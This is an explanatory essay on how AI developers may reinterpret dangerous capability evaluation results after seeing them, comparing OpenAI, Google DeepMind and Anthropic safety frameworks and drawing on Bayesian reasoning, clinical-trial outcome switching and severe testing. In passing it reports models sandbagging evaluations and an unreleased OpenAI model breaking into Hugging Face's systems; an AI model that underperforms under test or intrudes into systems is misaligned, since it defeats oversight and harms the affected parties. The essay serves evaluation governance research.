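# Reinterpreting Dangerous Capability Test Results After Seeing Them

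## How a capability test result is meant to lead to a decision

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would materially help cause severe harm, such as guiding an untrained person through making a biological weapon. The companies that build the most advanced models run these tests before release and often during training. Many of them have also published a safety framework, a policy stating which capabilities require which safeguards, so that a worrying result should lead to a response the company chose beforehand. Sometimes a worrying result leads to an argument about what it means instead. The developer may find a fault in the test, replace the test with a harder one, or decide that the threshold meant something else all along. Post-hoc reinterpretation means changing the interpretation of a result after seeing it, whether as an honest correction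 or an excuse.

To see where reinterpretation can enter, it helps to know how the process should run when nobody reinterprets anything.

### From a feared harm to a decision

OpenAI's biology testing is a convenient example because the company has described nearly every step. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts from the harm of more frequent biological or chemical attacks by terrorists or other non-state groups using existing kinds of weapons.

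OpenAI then identifies what a model would have to be able to do to make that harm significantly more likely. This level of ability is a capability threshold, and the framework requires a response once a model reaches it. OpenAI labels the threshold for this harm "High". A model reaches it if it can give novices (people with only a basic technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats.

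Counterfactual uplift is the difference between what people can do with a model and what they could do without it. A model that recites a textbook adds little, since a novice could have read the textbook. OpenAI measures uplift against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) compares against a world without generative AI, and for novel weapons Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) compares against a world in which the best models are those of 2023. The same model could therefore show somewhat different uplift at different companies.

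Nobody can test this threshold directly, since that would mean giving novices a model and seeing whether they produced a weapon. So developers use proxy tests, measurable tasks that stand in for the dangerous ability. OpenAI asks the model for sensitive information across five stages of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Domain experts wrote the questions, which cover topics such as troubleshooting laboratory processes. OpenAI also checks whether the model can use relevant tools, for instance to order precursor materials online.

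Other developers use different proxies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that studies and tests advanced models, compares twelve companies' policies and describes how Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Anthropic ran uplift trials to measure how much the model helped novices, tested whether it could automate acquiring pathogens, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public biology benchmark. An uplift trial measures something much closer to what the threshold describes than a set of questions does, but it takes far more work to run.

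The score on any of these tests depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, fine-tuning and repeated attempts testers use to get a model's best performance. OpenAI aims to elicit as much as a determined attacker could. Its testers use the highest-capability settings and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work in many steps). They also use a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, because a refusal would otherwise look like an inability.

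For each automated test, OpenAI also sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have reached the capability threshold. A more general term is "warning line", meaning a score on a proxy test that is set below the capability threshold and should trigger closer assessment or precaution. As an invented example, suppose the warning line on a troubleshooting test is 60 percent and a new model scores 68 percent.

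OpenAI's staff put that score of 68 in a report, along with any observations that should affect how to read it, and send the report to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. The group makes the determination, the formal judgment of whether the model has reached the capability threshold. It weighs the score alongside all the other evidence, including how sound the test was. If the group finds that the model has reached High, OpenAI may not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The group reviews those safeguards and recommends for or against deployment. OpenAI's leadership then makes the final decision, overseen by a board committee.

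So a score of 68 means rather little on its own. People chose which harm to test for, wrote the questions and set the threshold at 60, and other people will decide what it means that the model exceeded it.

### What low and high scores can show

The argument from a low score is that a model able to walk a novice through making a weapon could also answer most of the troubleshooting questions, so a model that cannot answer them lacks that ability. Such a finding is a rule-out, meaning that the model is too weak on the proxy to have the dangerous ability.

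A high score removes the reason for calling the model safe, but it does not show that the model is dangerous. Answering questions about a procedure is only part of helping someone carry it out, and a model could answer the questions well but be poor at helping.

Some made-up probabilities show how lopsided this is. Say the developer gives a new model a 20 percent chance of having the dangerous ability before the test. A model with the ability would score below the line only 2 percent of the time, and a model without it would do so 60 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the model is dangerous after a low score is

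(0.2 × 0.02) / (0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.8 percent,

and after a high score it is

(0.2 × 0.98) / (0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 38 percent.

Even after the high score, the model probably lacks the ability. But few people would release a model without safeguards at those odds, and the developer now needs other evidence before it can call the model harmless.

The imbalance comes from placing the line conservatively. A developer that sets the line low will catch nearly every dangerous model, but also many harmless ones. With the numbers above, about 62 percent of alarms are false. The awkward consequence is that a developer that dismisses a particular alarm as false may well be right, because the test's designers expected and accepted false alarms.

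The rule-out depends almost entirely on the 2 percent figure. If careless elicitation raises it to 30 percent and the other figures stay the same, a low score leaves an 11 percent chance of danger. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do, since users may later find better techniques. The company also lists sandbagging as a concern, where a model performs differently under test than in real conditions. It plans to find elicitation methods that overcome the problem or to assume a conservative upper bound on the score. Google DeepMind has another reason to leave a gap below the threshold. Its lines should flag a model that might reach the dangerous level before the next full assessment.

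OpenAI applied rule-out reasoning to cybersecurity in August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached "Critical", the higher of OpenAI's two capability thresholds. Although OpenAI had not shown that Astra had the capability, it began to require monitoring whenever Astra ran with tools, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). After more testing, OpenAI determined in *Path to Astra*, on September 1, that Astra did meet the threshold, the first of its models to do so. The precaution came about three weeks before the determination, and this order is the one that the logic of a warning line calls for.

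### If-then commitments

In 2023, METR introduced the concept of a frontier safety policy, which ties test results to promised responses, and Anthropic published the first one that September. These policies rested on if-then commitments. If a model reaches a certain capability, the developer will have certain safeguards in place or will stop. A later edition of Anthropic's policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), describes the company's original promise as one not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures would keep the risk acceptable. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish broadly similar policies, and METR counted twelve published policies by December 2025.

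The form was appealing because people who disagreed about whether or when dangerous models would arrive could still agree on what to do if one did. It also meant the developer would decide on its response before anyone knew which product that response might delay.

The promise binds only if people can check whether the "if" has been met. Anthropic's first policy relied on tests specified in advance and on fixed numbers, such as a sixfold safety buffer and a rule that elicitation should use 1 percent of compute. In October 2024 the company replaced these with an affirmative case that a model is sufficiently far from the threshold. Anthropic explained that predefined tests could miss emerging risks or prove too conservative, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. It also judged the science of evaluation too immature to determine how large the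 buffer should be. These are reasonable grounds, but a developer writes an affirmative case after the results are known, which leaves it more room for judgment than a threshold fixed in advance would.

### What the three frameworks require now

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have settled on different amounts of advance commitment. All three leave the determination to people inside the company.

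**OpenAI** has the most explicit procedure of the three. When a score passes its indicative threshold, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold and recommend safeguards, or it can order a "deep dive", such as testing by human experts or a laboratory study. When scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the group can find that the model has not crossed the capability threshold and that no further action is needed. The framework does not specify how strong the evidence from a deep dive must be to outweigh a high score.

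A finding of High requires safeguards before external release and tighter security during development. A finding of Critical also requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The Safety Advisory Group can recommend changes to the framework, and leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was still rewriting it in August 2026, when Astra was already under suspicion.

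**Google DeepMind** calls its warning lines "alert thresholds" and its main capability thresholds "Critical Capability Levels". In biology, a model reaches the critical level when it gives actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to produce additional expected harm "at severe scale". Under version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, when a model passes an alert threshold, the company assesses how close it is to the critical level and then draws up a response plan. Most plans will centre on safeguards. But if Google DeepMind judges that the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include updating the alert threshold.

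That clause makes some sense, since a line that every harmless model crosses no longer gives useful warning. But it also means that when a model crosses the line, one thing the developer can do is move it.

Before a model at the critical level can go to outside users, "the appropriate governance function" must accept the remaining risk based on a safety case, a structured argument that the deployment is safe enough. Google DeepMind reviews the framework at least once a year, and "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review the new version. One commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the update overall but criticises the governance section as thin and the framework as reliant on internal judgment with limited external accountability. The framework's wording supports this criticism, because an outsider cannot tell from it who would have to accept the risk.

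**Anthropic** commits to the least detail about tests. Version 3.4 of its policy took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in December. The policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and deploy weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches the higher one if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the world-leading specialists whose scarcity now limits the development of novel weapons. For the lower threshold, Anthropic plans to keep or improve its existing protections, which include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, controls on who can bypass the classifiers, and security measures. For the higher one, it plans protections at least as strong across a wider range of uses.

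The policy has no warning lines for biology. Anthropic states that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail on what evaluations will determine" whether a model has passed a threshold. Instead, it publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it discusses whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds and gives its argument for how much risk its models pose. Internal specialists draft the report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and what to deploy.

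Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, normally learn of the decision afterwards. Their approval is required only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway. The board must approve amendments to the policy, in consultation with the trust, and Anthropic must publish each new version with a record of the changes by the day it takes effect. The chief executive and the officer propose those amendments, so the two people who judge a model against a threshold can also propose changing the threshold.

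### Who pays for an unwelcome result

In August 2026 OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold, as did many workloads involving Astra. The company estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the workloads it monitored. Astra's test result was only part of the reason for these measures, because another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Still, a developer that treats a score as a warning can expect similar delay and expense, which it can avoid if it finds a reason to discount the score.

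Anthropic acknowledges that one company's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and it would prefer third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate. For now, the developer decides. Its staff usually know the test best and are the most likely to find a real fault in it, but they also work for the company that would be worse off if they found none.

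## What counts as reinterpreting a result after seeing it

Post-hoc reinterpretation is when a developer changes what a test result means after learning the result. The result must already have had a meaning, which the developer had either written down or implied by the way it used the test. This definition covers both fixing a broken test and explaining away a good one, because developers that have done either can write nearly the same paragraph in a system card, the report on a model's tests that a developer usually publishes when it releases the model.

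Motivated discounting is the kind of reinterpretation that deserves criticism. The evidence does not justify it, and it favours the conclusion the developer would prefer.

### What the score meant beforehand

The invented model from earlier scores 68 percent on a troubleshooting test with a warning line of 60 percent. Whether anyone has reinterpreted that score depends on what the line meant. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, gives an example of a line with a clear meaning. Its imaginary developer registers a line of 60 percent in advance because human novices score 60. A lower score counts as ruling out the dangerous ability, while a higher one is only "minor evidence" of it, and the developer must test further.

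On that reading, a score of 68 only requires the developer to do more testing. Suppose the developer runs an uplift trial, finds that novices do no better with the model than without it, and determines that the model is below the capability threshold. It has not reinterpreted any result, although a reader who compared only the 68 with the 60 might think it had. If it skips the extra testing because 68 no longer seems worrying, it has reinterpreted the score. If it runs the trial, dislikes the outcome and only then decides that the trial was too small to count, it has reinterpreted the trial's result.

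A developer can also accept a warning and argue openly that the model is still safe enough. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. These judgments are compatible because Anthropic regards that threshold, a doubling of the pace of AI progress, as a potential early warning rather than a sign that the danger has arrived, according to a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

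### Four things a developer can dispute

The score of 68 leads to safeguards only if it reflects what the model can do on the task, success on the task is evidence about real harm, the test remains in use, and the threshold stays where it was. A developer can dispute any of these conditions, and would write a different sentence in the system card for each.

One way to reinterpret a result is to dispute the **measurement** by arguing that 68 percent is not the model's true score. Someone might claim contamination, meaning that the model encountered the test's questions or answers in training or during the test. They might say, "Twenty-five of the 100 questions had appeared in the training data, and on the other 75 the model scored 59 percent." They could also argue that the answer key was wrong, or object to the elicitation, which is how testers drew out the model's abilities. For example,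 they might say, "Our testers gave the model ten attempts at each question and counted the best, but a novice would not know which answer to trust."

A developer that accepts a score of 68 can still dispute the inference from the test to harm. It might argue that the model answers written questions about laboratory problems well, but that novices fail mainly because they lack hands-on skill, which the test does not measure.

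A developer can also reinterpret a result by retiring the **test**, as in "Our recent models all score between 65 and 70 percent, about as high as the ambiguous questions allow, so we have moved to a harder test, on which the new model scored 31 percent." The argument is that the old test is saturated, meaning that models score so high on it that it no longer distinguishes between them.

The developer can also change the **threshold**. It might say, "We have clarified that the threshold refers to models that can guide a novice through every stage of making a weapon, which this model cannot do." Or it could raise the warning line from 60 to 75 percent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists new wording for two of the company's thresholds, though an update alone does not show that a test result prompted it.

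The choice also affects later models. If the developer only corrects the score, the threshold stays at 60 for the next model. If it sets a new threshold, that applies to every later model. The argument about hands-on skill would apply equally to a model that scored 90, so a developer that relies on it has in effect stopped using the test as a source of warnings. Retiring the test removes the threshold, and 31 percent on the new test means little until someone works out what score should cause concern.

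### Similar practices that fall outside the definition

If the developer leaves the 68 out of its system card, it withholds the result without changing what the result means. McCaslin and colleagues describe a subtler form of withholding, in which a developer reports only the scores of a model with its safeguards switched on. This can make the model look less dangerous than it is.

Sandbagging by the model affects the score itself, and the developer may be as deceived as anyone else. Sandbagging leads to reinterpretation only if the developer discovers it. If a developer learns that its model held back when it scored 45, and stops treating that score as reassuring, the developer has reinterpreted the result with good reason.

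Developers also revise their thresholds when no result is at stake. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' safety frameworks. Zhu found that 75 percent of the changes weakened or removed a commitment, and that the developers' own accounts did not identify 64 percent of the material changes. Zhu did not compare the documents with test results, so the figures show that developers often loosen their commitments, but not how often a test result led them to do so.

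Knowing a result can be a matter of degree. Evans (2007), in *When and How Can Endpoints Be Changed*, warns that doctors running a clinical trial may get a "sense" of the outcome before anyone has analysed the data. An AI developer's staff are in a similar position if an unfinished version of a model has scored 57 and they expect the finished one to pass the line at 60. If they then move the line to 75, they do so before the finished model scores 68, but they still reinterpret the 57, which was three points below the line and is now eighteen below it.

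A company that calls a model its safest ever for publicity may be exaggerating, but this does not count as reinterpreting a result, because the company has not changed what any particular score means.

### Outcome switching and HARKing

Medicine has dealt with this problem for longer. Before a clinical trial starts, researchers name a primary outcome, the main measure they will use to judge the treatment. Outcome switching means replacing it with another one later. Evans describes the Physicians' Health Study, which tested whether aspirin reduced deaths. Interim data suggested that it would not, but provided evidence that aspirin prevented heart attacks. Despite this evidence, the US Food and Drug Administration did not approve aspirin for preventing heart attacks, because the researchers had not made this their primary outcome.

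Researchers often change a clinical trial's outcomes and seldom disclose the change. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* (Holst, Haslberger and colleagues, 2023) examined a random sample of 292 trials involving German university medical centres. Researchers had changed a primary outcome in 55 percent of them (161 trials), and in 23 percent the change was major, such as adding or dropping a primary outcome. The researchers acknowledged the change in the published article for 2 of the 161.

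These are not all cases of switching after seeing the data. Holst and colleagues could tell when researchers edited the public trial registry, but not what the researchers knew at the time. In 9 percent of the 1,746 trials from which Holst and colleagues drew their sample, researchers edited a primary outcome in the registry between the end of the trial and publication, when they were most likely to have seen results.

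Psychologists have a related term, HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". *HARKing* (Kerr, 1998) defines it as presenting a hypothesis based on one's results as if it had come before them. HARKing therefore involves concealment, which post-hoc reinterpretation does not require. A developer that prints any of the sentences above tells readers that it has a reason to set the score aside. It would come closer to HARKing if it falsely claimed that it had only ever meant the warning line as a rough guide.

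A researcher who switches outcomes or invents a hypothesis after seeing the results usually wants to report an effect, whereas an AI developer usually wants to report that its model lacks a dangerous capability.

Kerr suspected that HARKing does more harm than good but conceded that the question was complex. Rubin (2022) argues in *The Costs of HARKing* that the supposed harms are misconceived, have other causes or lack evidence. That argument is easier to make for science than for a release decision, because other scientists can test a late hypothesis on new data, while a model may already be in use by the time anyone tests its developer's late explanation.

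### Hard cases

**The developer never stated a threshold.** This was normal until recently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examined the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that none of the developers had specified concretely what would have falsified their conclusions about the model's capabilities. In o3's report, the model matched or beat human experts on three of the four biology tests, but *new website analyzing ai companies model evals* points out that OpenAI did not explain what results would have changed its mind.

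Such scores can still have an implied meaning. A developer that would have presented a score of 45 as reassuring has implied that 68 is less so. If it chose human experts as the comparison, it has implied that beating them matters. If no meaning was implied, the developer is interpreting the score for the first time, and the fair criticism is that it should have done so earlier. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that thresholds be agreed on while a test is being designed, "not debated during evaluation".

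Under this definition, a developer that never commits in advance to what a result would mean can never be guilty of reinterpreting it. That is unfortunate, but dropping the requirement seems worse, because any judgment about an unexpected score would then count as reinterpretation.

A vague line falls somewhere in between. Evans imagines a trial whose stated outcome is "CD4 count", a measure of immune cells. The researchers could later pick whichever version looks best: the count at week 24, the change since the start or the number of patients whose count doubled. A line of "60 percent" is just as vague if the developer has not specified how many attempts the model gets or which tools it may use. Picking the most convenient reading afterwards is a reinterpretation if a reasonable reader would have taken the line to mean something else.

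**The definition still applies if the developer stated the line only internally.** If staff wrote in a memo that a score of 60 was a cause for concern, and the developer later publishes that 68 is not, the meaning has changed, even though no outsider can tell. This is why McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to register their interpretations beforehand, either in public or with a credible third party. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) claims that registration "prevents post-hoc reframing". That seems too strong, because McCaslin and colleagues let a developer change its registered interpretation if it acknowledges the change. Registration therefore mainly makes reinterpretation visible.

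**The developer reinterprets towards more danger.** Suppose the model scores 52, and the testers then discover that their software had been cutting off its longer answers. They stop treating the score as ruling out the dangerous capability. This is post-hoc reinterpretation, but it isn't motivated discounting, because it goes against the developer's interests. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to find a way around a threshold when a model crosses it harmlessly, and to act when a model is obviously risky but technically falls short. To judge whether a developer is biased, an observer has to count reinterpretations towards both more and less danger, because a developer that corrects every error it finds will sometimes reach a conclusion it doesn't want.

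**A sincere team overcorrects.** Suppose the staff believe that leaked questions explain the score of 68. They check in a hurry, overestimate the number of leaked questions and report a corrected score of 59, when a careful check would have given 66. The evidence doesn't justify their correction and the result suits their employer, so this is motivated discounting under the definition, even though they didn't mean to mislead anyone.

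### Whether intent should matter

Calling the team's reinterpretation "motivated" could seem unfair, because the word sounds like an accusation. A hurried biologist is different from a company like Merck, which, according to McCaslin and colleagues, purposely obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years. Better checks would help the biologist, but they would do little about a company that is hiding what it knows.

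But sincerity is a poor test of whether a conclusion is sound, because people tend to be convinced by arguments for what they want to be true. *COMPare*, a study of how researchers responded to letters about 58 misreported trials, describes a team that defended its outcomes on the grounds that it had fixed them before unblinding, when researchers learn which patients received which treatment. The team may well have believed that this was enough, but reporting guidelines require researchers to declare any change they make to the outcomes after a trial begins, as *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* confirms.

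A definition that required intent would also be hard to apply. Outsiders can check whether a correction was justified and whom it favoured, but they can rarely find out what the staff were thinking, so almost every case would turn into an argument about someone's character. And a model released without the safeguards it needed is equally dangerous whatever the staff intended.

"Motivated" should describe the developer's incentives rather than anyone's state of mind. The drawback is that any single case may be an ordinary mistake that happened to suit the company. Over many cases, though, ordinary mistakes should sometimes help the company and sometimes hurt it, so a lopsided pattern is evidence of bias whatever anyone intended. Zhu found such a pattern in revisions to safety frameworks. Developers' accounts did not fully identify 70 percent of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared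 with 52 percent of those that strengthened one. The exact gap is uncertain because Zhu used an AI model for the first round of coding and had no independent human coder, but measuring it did not require knowing why any developer's account was incomplete.

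## Why a warning that can be explained away is weak evidence

A developer's claim that a model is safe depends on both the test it ran and how the developer responds to bad results. The response is easy to overlook because a developer that explains away alarms and one that acts on them could use the same test. Some more invented figures show how much the response matters.

### What a "safe" verdict is worth

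In a hypothetical group of 1,000 new models, 200 have a dangerous ability. A test flags 90 percent of the dangerous models and 10 percent of the harmless ones, which comes to 180 dangerous models and 80 harmless ones. Of the 740 models it does not flag, 20 are dangerous. If the developer calls only those 740 safe, a model called safe has a 2.7 percent chance of being dangerous (20 in 740). A flagged model has a 69 percent chance of being dangerous (180 in 260).

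Now suppose the developer explains away half of its alarms for reasons unrelated to whether the model is dangerous, such as a close release date. It now also calls 90 flagged dangerous models and 40 flagged harmless ones safe. Of the 870 models it calls safe, 110 are dangerous, or 12.6 percent. If it explains away every alarm, it calls all 1,000 models safe, and the chance that a model is dangerous is 20 percent, the same as before the test.

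Real developers presumably have better reasons than that. If a developer explains away 80 percent of false alarms and only 20 percent of true ones, a model judged safe has a 6.7 percent chance of being dangerous, and an alarm the developer doesn't explain away is correct 90 percent of the time.

| Alarms the developer explains away | Dangerous models it calls safe (of 200) | Harmless models it flags (of 800) | Chance of danger after "safe" | Chance of danger after a surviving alarm |
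|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 | 2.7% | 69% |
| Half, regardless of truth | 110 | 40 | 12.6% | 69% |
| All | 200 | 0 | 20% | no alarms survive |
| 20% of true, 80% of false | 56 | 16 | 6.7% | 90% |

More generally, if the developer explains away a share *t* of true alarms and a share *f* of false ones, Bayes' rule gives

P(dangerous | "safe") = 0.2(0.1 + 0.9*t*) / [0.2(0.1 + 0.9*t*) + 0.8(0.9 + 0.1*f*)].

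The chance that a model judged "safe" is dangerous depends almost entirely on *t*, the share of real warnings the developer dismisses. With *t* at 20 percent, raising *f*, the share of false alarms it exposes, from zero to 100 percent only lowers that chance from 7.2 to 6.5 percent. A long record of exposing false alarms is therefore very little evidence of how reliable a developer's "safe" verdicts are. Readers would also need to know how many real warnings it dismissed, which is much harder to find out because a dangerous model may be in use for a long time before anyone misuses it.

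### Missed dangers against false alarms

The selective developer misses 36 more dangerous models than a developer that accepts every alarm, but it avoids placing safeguards on 64 harmless ones. That tradeoff is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous model is less than about 1.8 times as bad as restricting a harmless one (64 divided by 36). This might be true for a minor harm, but it is hard to see how it could be true for a biological attack. The developer may judge the tradeoff differently, because it bears the burden of false alarms itself, while a missed danger mostly harms other people.

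The selective developer does gain something, because staff have more reason to act on an alarm that is right 90 percent of the time. But 36 of the 100 models whose alarms it explained away are dangerous, so a model with a dismissed alarm is still more worrying than an untested one. To lower that share to the original 20 percent, the developer would have to be nine times as likely to dismiss a false alarm as a true one. To lower it to 2.7 percent, the share among models that never raised an alarm, it would have to be 81 times as likely. If it still dismissed 80 percent of false alarms, it could then dismiss only about 1 percent of true ones.

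A system card that gives only the verdict doesn't distinguish these 100 models from the 740 that passed without an alarm. A reader who knows only that a model was judged "safe" should put the probability that it is dangerous at 6.7 percent. Learning that the developer dismissed an alarm should raise that to 36 percent. This is a good reason for the detailed reporting that McCaslin and colleagues want, which would let third parties assess a test.

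### Conservation of expected evidence

The figures in the table follow a general rule that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. If H is a hypothesis and E is a possible result, then

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E).

A test can reassure a developer only if some other result would have worried it, because the average of its possible estimates after the test, weighted by how likely each result is, must equal its estimate before the test. In the example, there is a 26 percent chance of an alarm, which would raise the estimate to 69 percent, and a 74 percent chance of no alarm, which would lower it to 2.7 percent. The weighted average is 20 percent, the same as the estimate before the test.

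Yudkowsky illustrates the rule with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and wrote about their trials in 1631. The court took a prisoner's fear as proof of guilt, but it also took a lack of fear as proof, because witches were supposed to put on a bold front. Anyone who attended a single trial would have heard only one of these arguments, and might have found it plausible. Readers of a system card are in much the same position, since they see how the developer explains the actual score but not how it would have explained a different score.

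The rule also implies that some excuses for an alarm make a pass less reassuring. Suppose a developer responds to an alarm by arguing that the test flags 60 percent of harmless models, rather than the 10 percent everyone had assumed. If the developer is right, the chance of danger after an alarm falls from 69 to 27 percent. But the chance of danger after a pass rises from 2.7 to 5.9 percent, because fewer harmless models pass. The developer should therefore lower its confidence in every earlier model that the test cleared.

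This doesn't apply in the same way to a fault that affects only one model, such as test questions that leaked into its training data. Finding a leak is new evidence, and it can be a good reason for the developer to change its mind. But the search must be one that could find no leak, and if it finds none, the developer must be willing to keep treating the result as a warning.

### Severity

The philosopher Deborah Mayo builds a theory of evidence on a similar idea. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she argues that we have no evidence for a claim if nobody has done anything to rule out the ways it could be false. When a method was practically guaranteed to find agreement with the claim, she calls the result "bad evidence, no test".

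Her fuller requirement, which she restates in *Severe Testing* (2025), is that the data must agree with the claim and that the claim must have been very unlikely to pass so well if it were false. Here the claim is that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so severity is the probability that a model with the ability would not have received a "safe" verdict. That probability is 90 percent for the developer that accepts every alarm, 72 percent for the selective one, 45 percent for the one that dismisses half at random, and zero for the one that dismisses them all.

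Unlike the percentages in the table, these do not depend on how many models are dangerous. If only one model in 1,000 were dangerous, a developer that dismissed every alarm would be right 99.9 percent of the time, but it would have tested nothing. Mayo stresses the difference between how probable a claim is and how well it has been tested. A developer's staff may have strong general reasons for believing that a model is harmless, but they should not present that belief as a test result.

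One of Mayo's cases resembles that of a developer that rejects a test after seeing an unwelcome result. Between 2007 and 2010, more than 100 patients signed up for trials at Duke University that promised chemotherapy tailored to their tumours, based on a prediction model by Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins. According to a student who raised concerns, the team had kept only the samples that fitted the model best and removed over half of the originals. Researchers at another cancer centre repeated the work with the test data kept separate and found that the predictions were no better than chance. Potti dismissed their result because they had not used his method. That was true, but his method had little or no ability to reveal that the model was unreliable.

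Severity also depends on the exact claim. In another of Mayo's examples, 100 temperature readings of the water a plant discharges average 152 degrees Fahrenheit, with a standard error of 1 degree. If the true average were 153, the readings would have averaged more than 152 in 84 percent of cases, so they are fairly good evidence that the true average is below 153. They are poor evidence that it is below 151, because if it were 151, they would have averaged more than 152 in only 16 percent of cases. A developer whose model scores close to a warning line may likewise have decent evidence that the model can't replace an expert but weak evidence that it can't help a novice.

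A developer's claim is sometimes so vague that no score could clearly count against it. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, gives an example from cybersecurity. OpenAI said that its models were not dangerous because they could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges. Its Deep Research system solved 70 percent of them, and OpenAI did not say what score would have been sufficient. Seventy percent may have been too low to matter, but without a stated threshold, nobody can work out how likely a dangerous model was to fall below it.

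### Whether it matters when an explanation was thought of

Some statisticians would object to making evidence depend on what a developer would have done with a different result. Many Bayesians accept the likelihood principle, under which the evidence in a result depends only on how probable each competing hypothesis makes that result, so it doesn't matter whether someone thought of a hypothesis before or after seeing the data. Mayo thinks it matters a great deal, because people can always construct a hypothesis that fits the data. She cites the statistician George Barnard's remark that there is always the rival hypothesis that things just had to turn out as they did.

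A Bayesian can reply that such a hypothesis deserves a very low prior probability. Mayo answers that the problem lies in the test's ability to find errors and has little to do with how believable the hypothesis is. Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, take a middle position. They agree that severity matters, but base it on how specific a hypothesis's predictions are, because a specific prediction makes an experiment more informative on average. In an example they borrow, one theory predicts rain in Turin on three days next month, and another predicts rain on the third, fourth and seventh. In a 30-day month, 4,060 patterns of rain would satisfy the first theory and only one would satisfy the second, so the second deserves more credit if it succeeds.

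The dispute makes no difference to a reader who sees only the verdict "safe". The verdict is then the data, and a Bayesian must also ask how often the developer would have issued it for a dangerous model. The two sides disagree about a reader who has the scores, the checks and everything else the developer knew, but few readers of system cards have all of that. Van Dongen and colleagues' point about specific predictions is useful either way. An explanation that a trial could prove wrong, such as "Novices with the model will complete no more steps than novices without it", is more useful than a vague excuse such as "High scores on this test don't carry over to the laboratory".

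### Forking paths

A developer can explain away a warning without looking for excuses. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, explain how honest researchers can mislead themselves even if they analyse their data only once. They choose a sensible analysis after seeing the data, but would have chosen a different, equally sensible one if the data had looked different. Gelman and Loken think this is common, and that researchers fail to recognise it because they hear it as an accusation of running many analyses and reporting the best.

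Their examples come mostly from psychology. One team reported that women were three times as likely to wear red or pink at peak fertility, which the team defined as days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle. Another team, in a paper on fertility and voting published in the same journal that year, used days 7 to 14, compared them with days 17 to 25 and left out the other days. Both choices are defensible. A pattern that appeared only for pink, or only among college students, would also have fitted the first team's theory. Each team saw only one dataset and probably felt that its choices were the only reasonable ones.

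An AI developer usually hopes to find no danger, but the mechanism is the same. Suppose there are five possible reasons to dismiss an alarm, such as leaked questions or a faulty answer key, and the developer will accept any one of them. Each reason looks convincing for 50 percent of false alarms and 20 percent of true ones, independently of the others. If only one reason were available, a "safe" verdict would leave a 6.9 percent chance that the model is dangerous. With all five, the developer finds at least one convincing reason to dismiss 67 percent of true alarms, and the chance of danger after a "safe" verdict rises to 15 percent. Its staff may write up only one reason per model, and each reason, taken alone, does help separate false alarms from true ones. The problem gets worse if they look for such reasons mainly when a score is high.

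Gelman and Loken imagine researchers replying that of course the analysis would have been different with different data, because they found what they found. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with this reply, but point out that researchers who make it can no longer claim their *p*-value, the probability of getting such an extreme result if there were no real effect. That probability is valid only if the analysis would have been the same whatever the data. Similarly, a developer can make this reply and keep its new reading of the alarm, but it can no longer quote the 2.7 percent, which holds only if it would have acted on every alarm.

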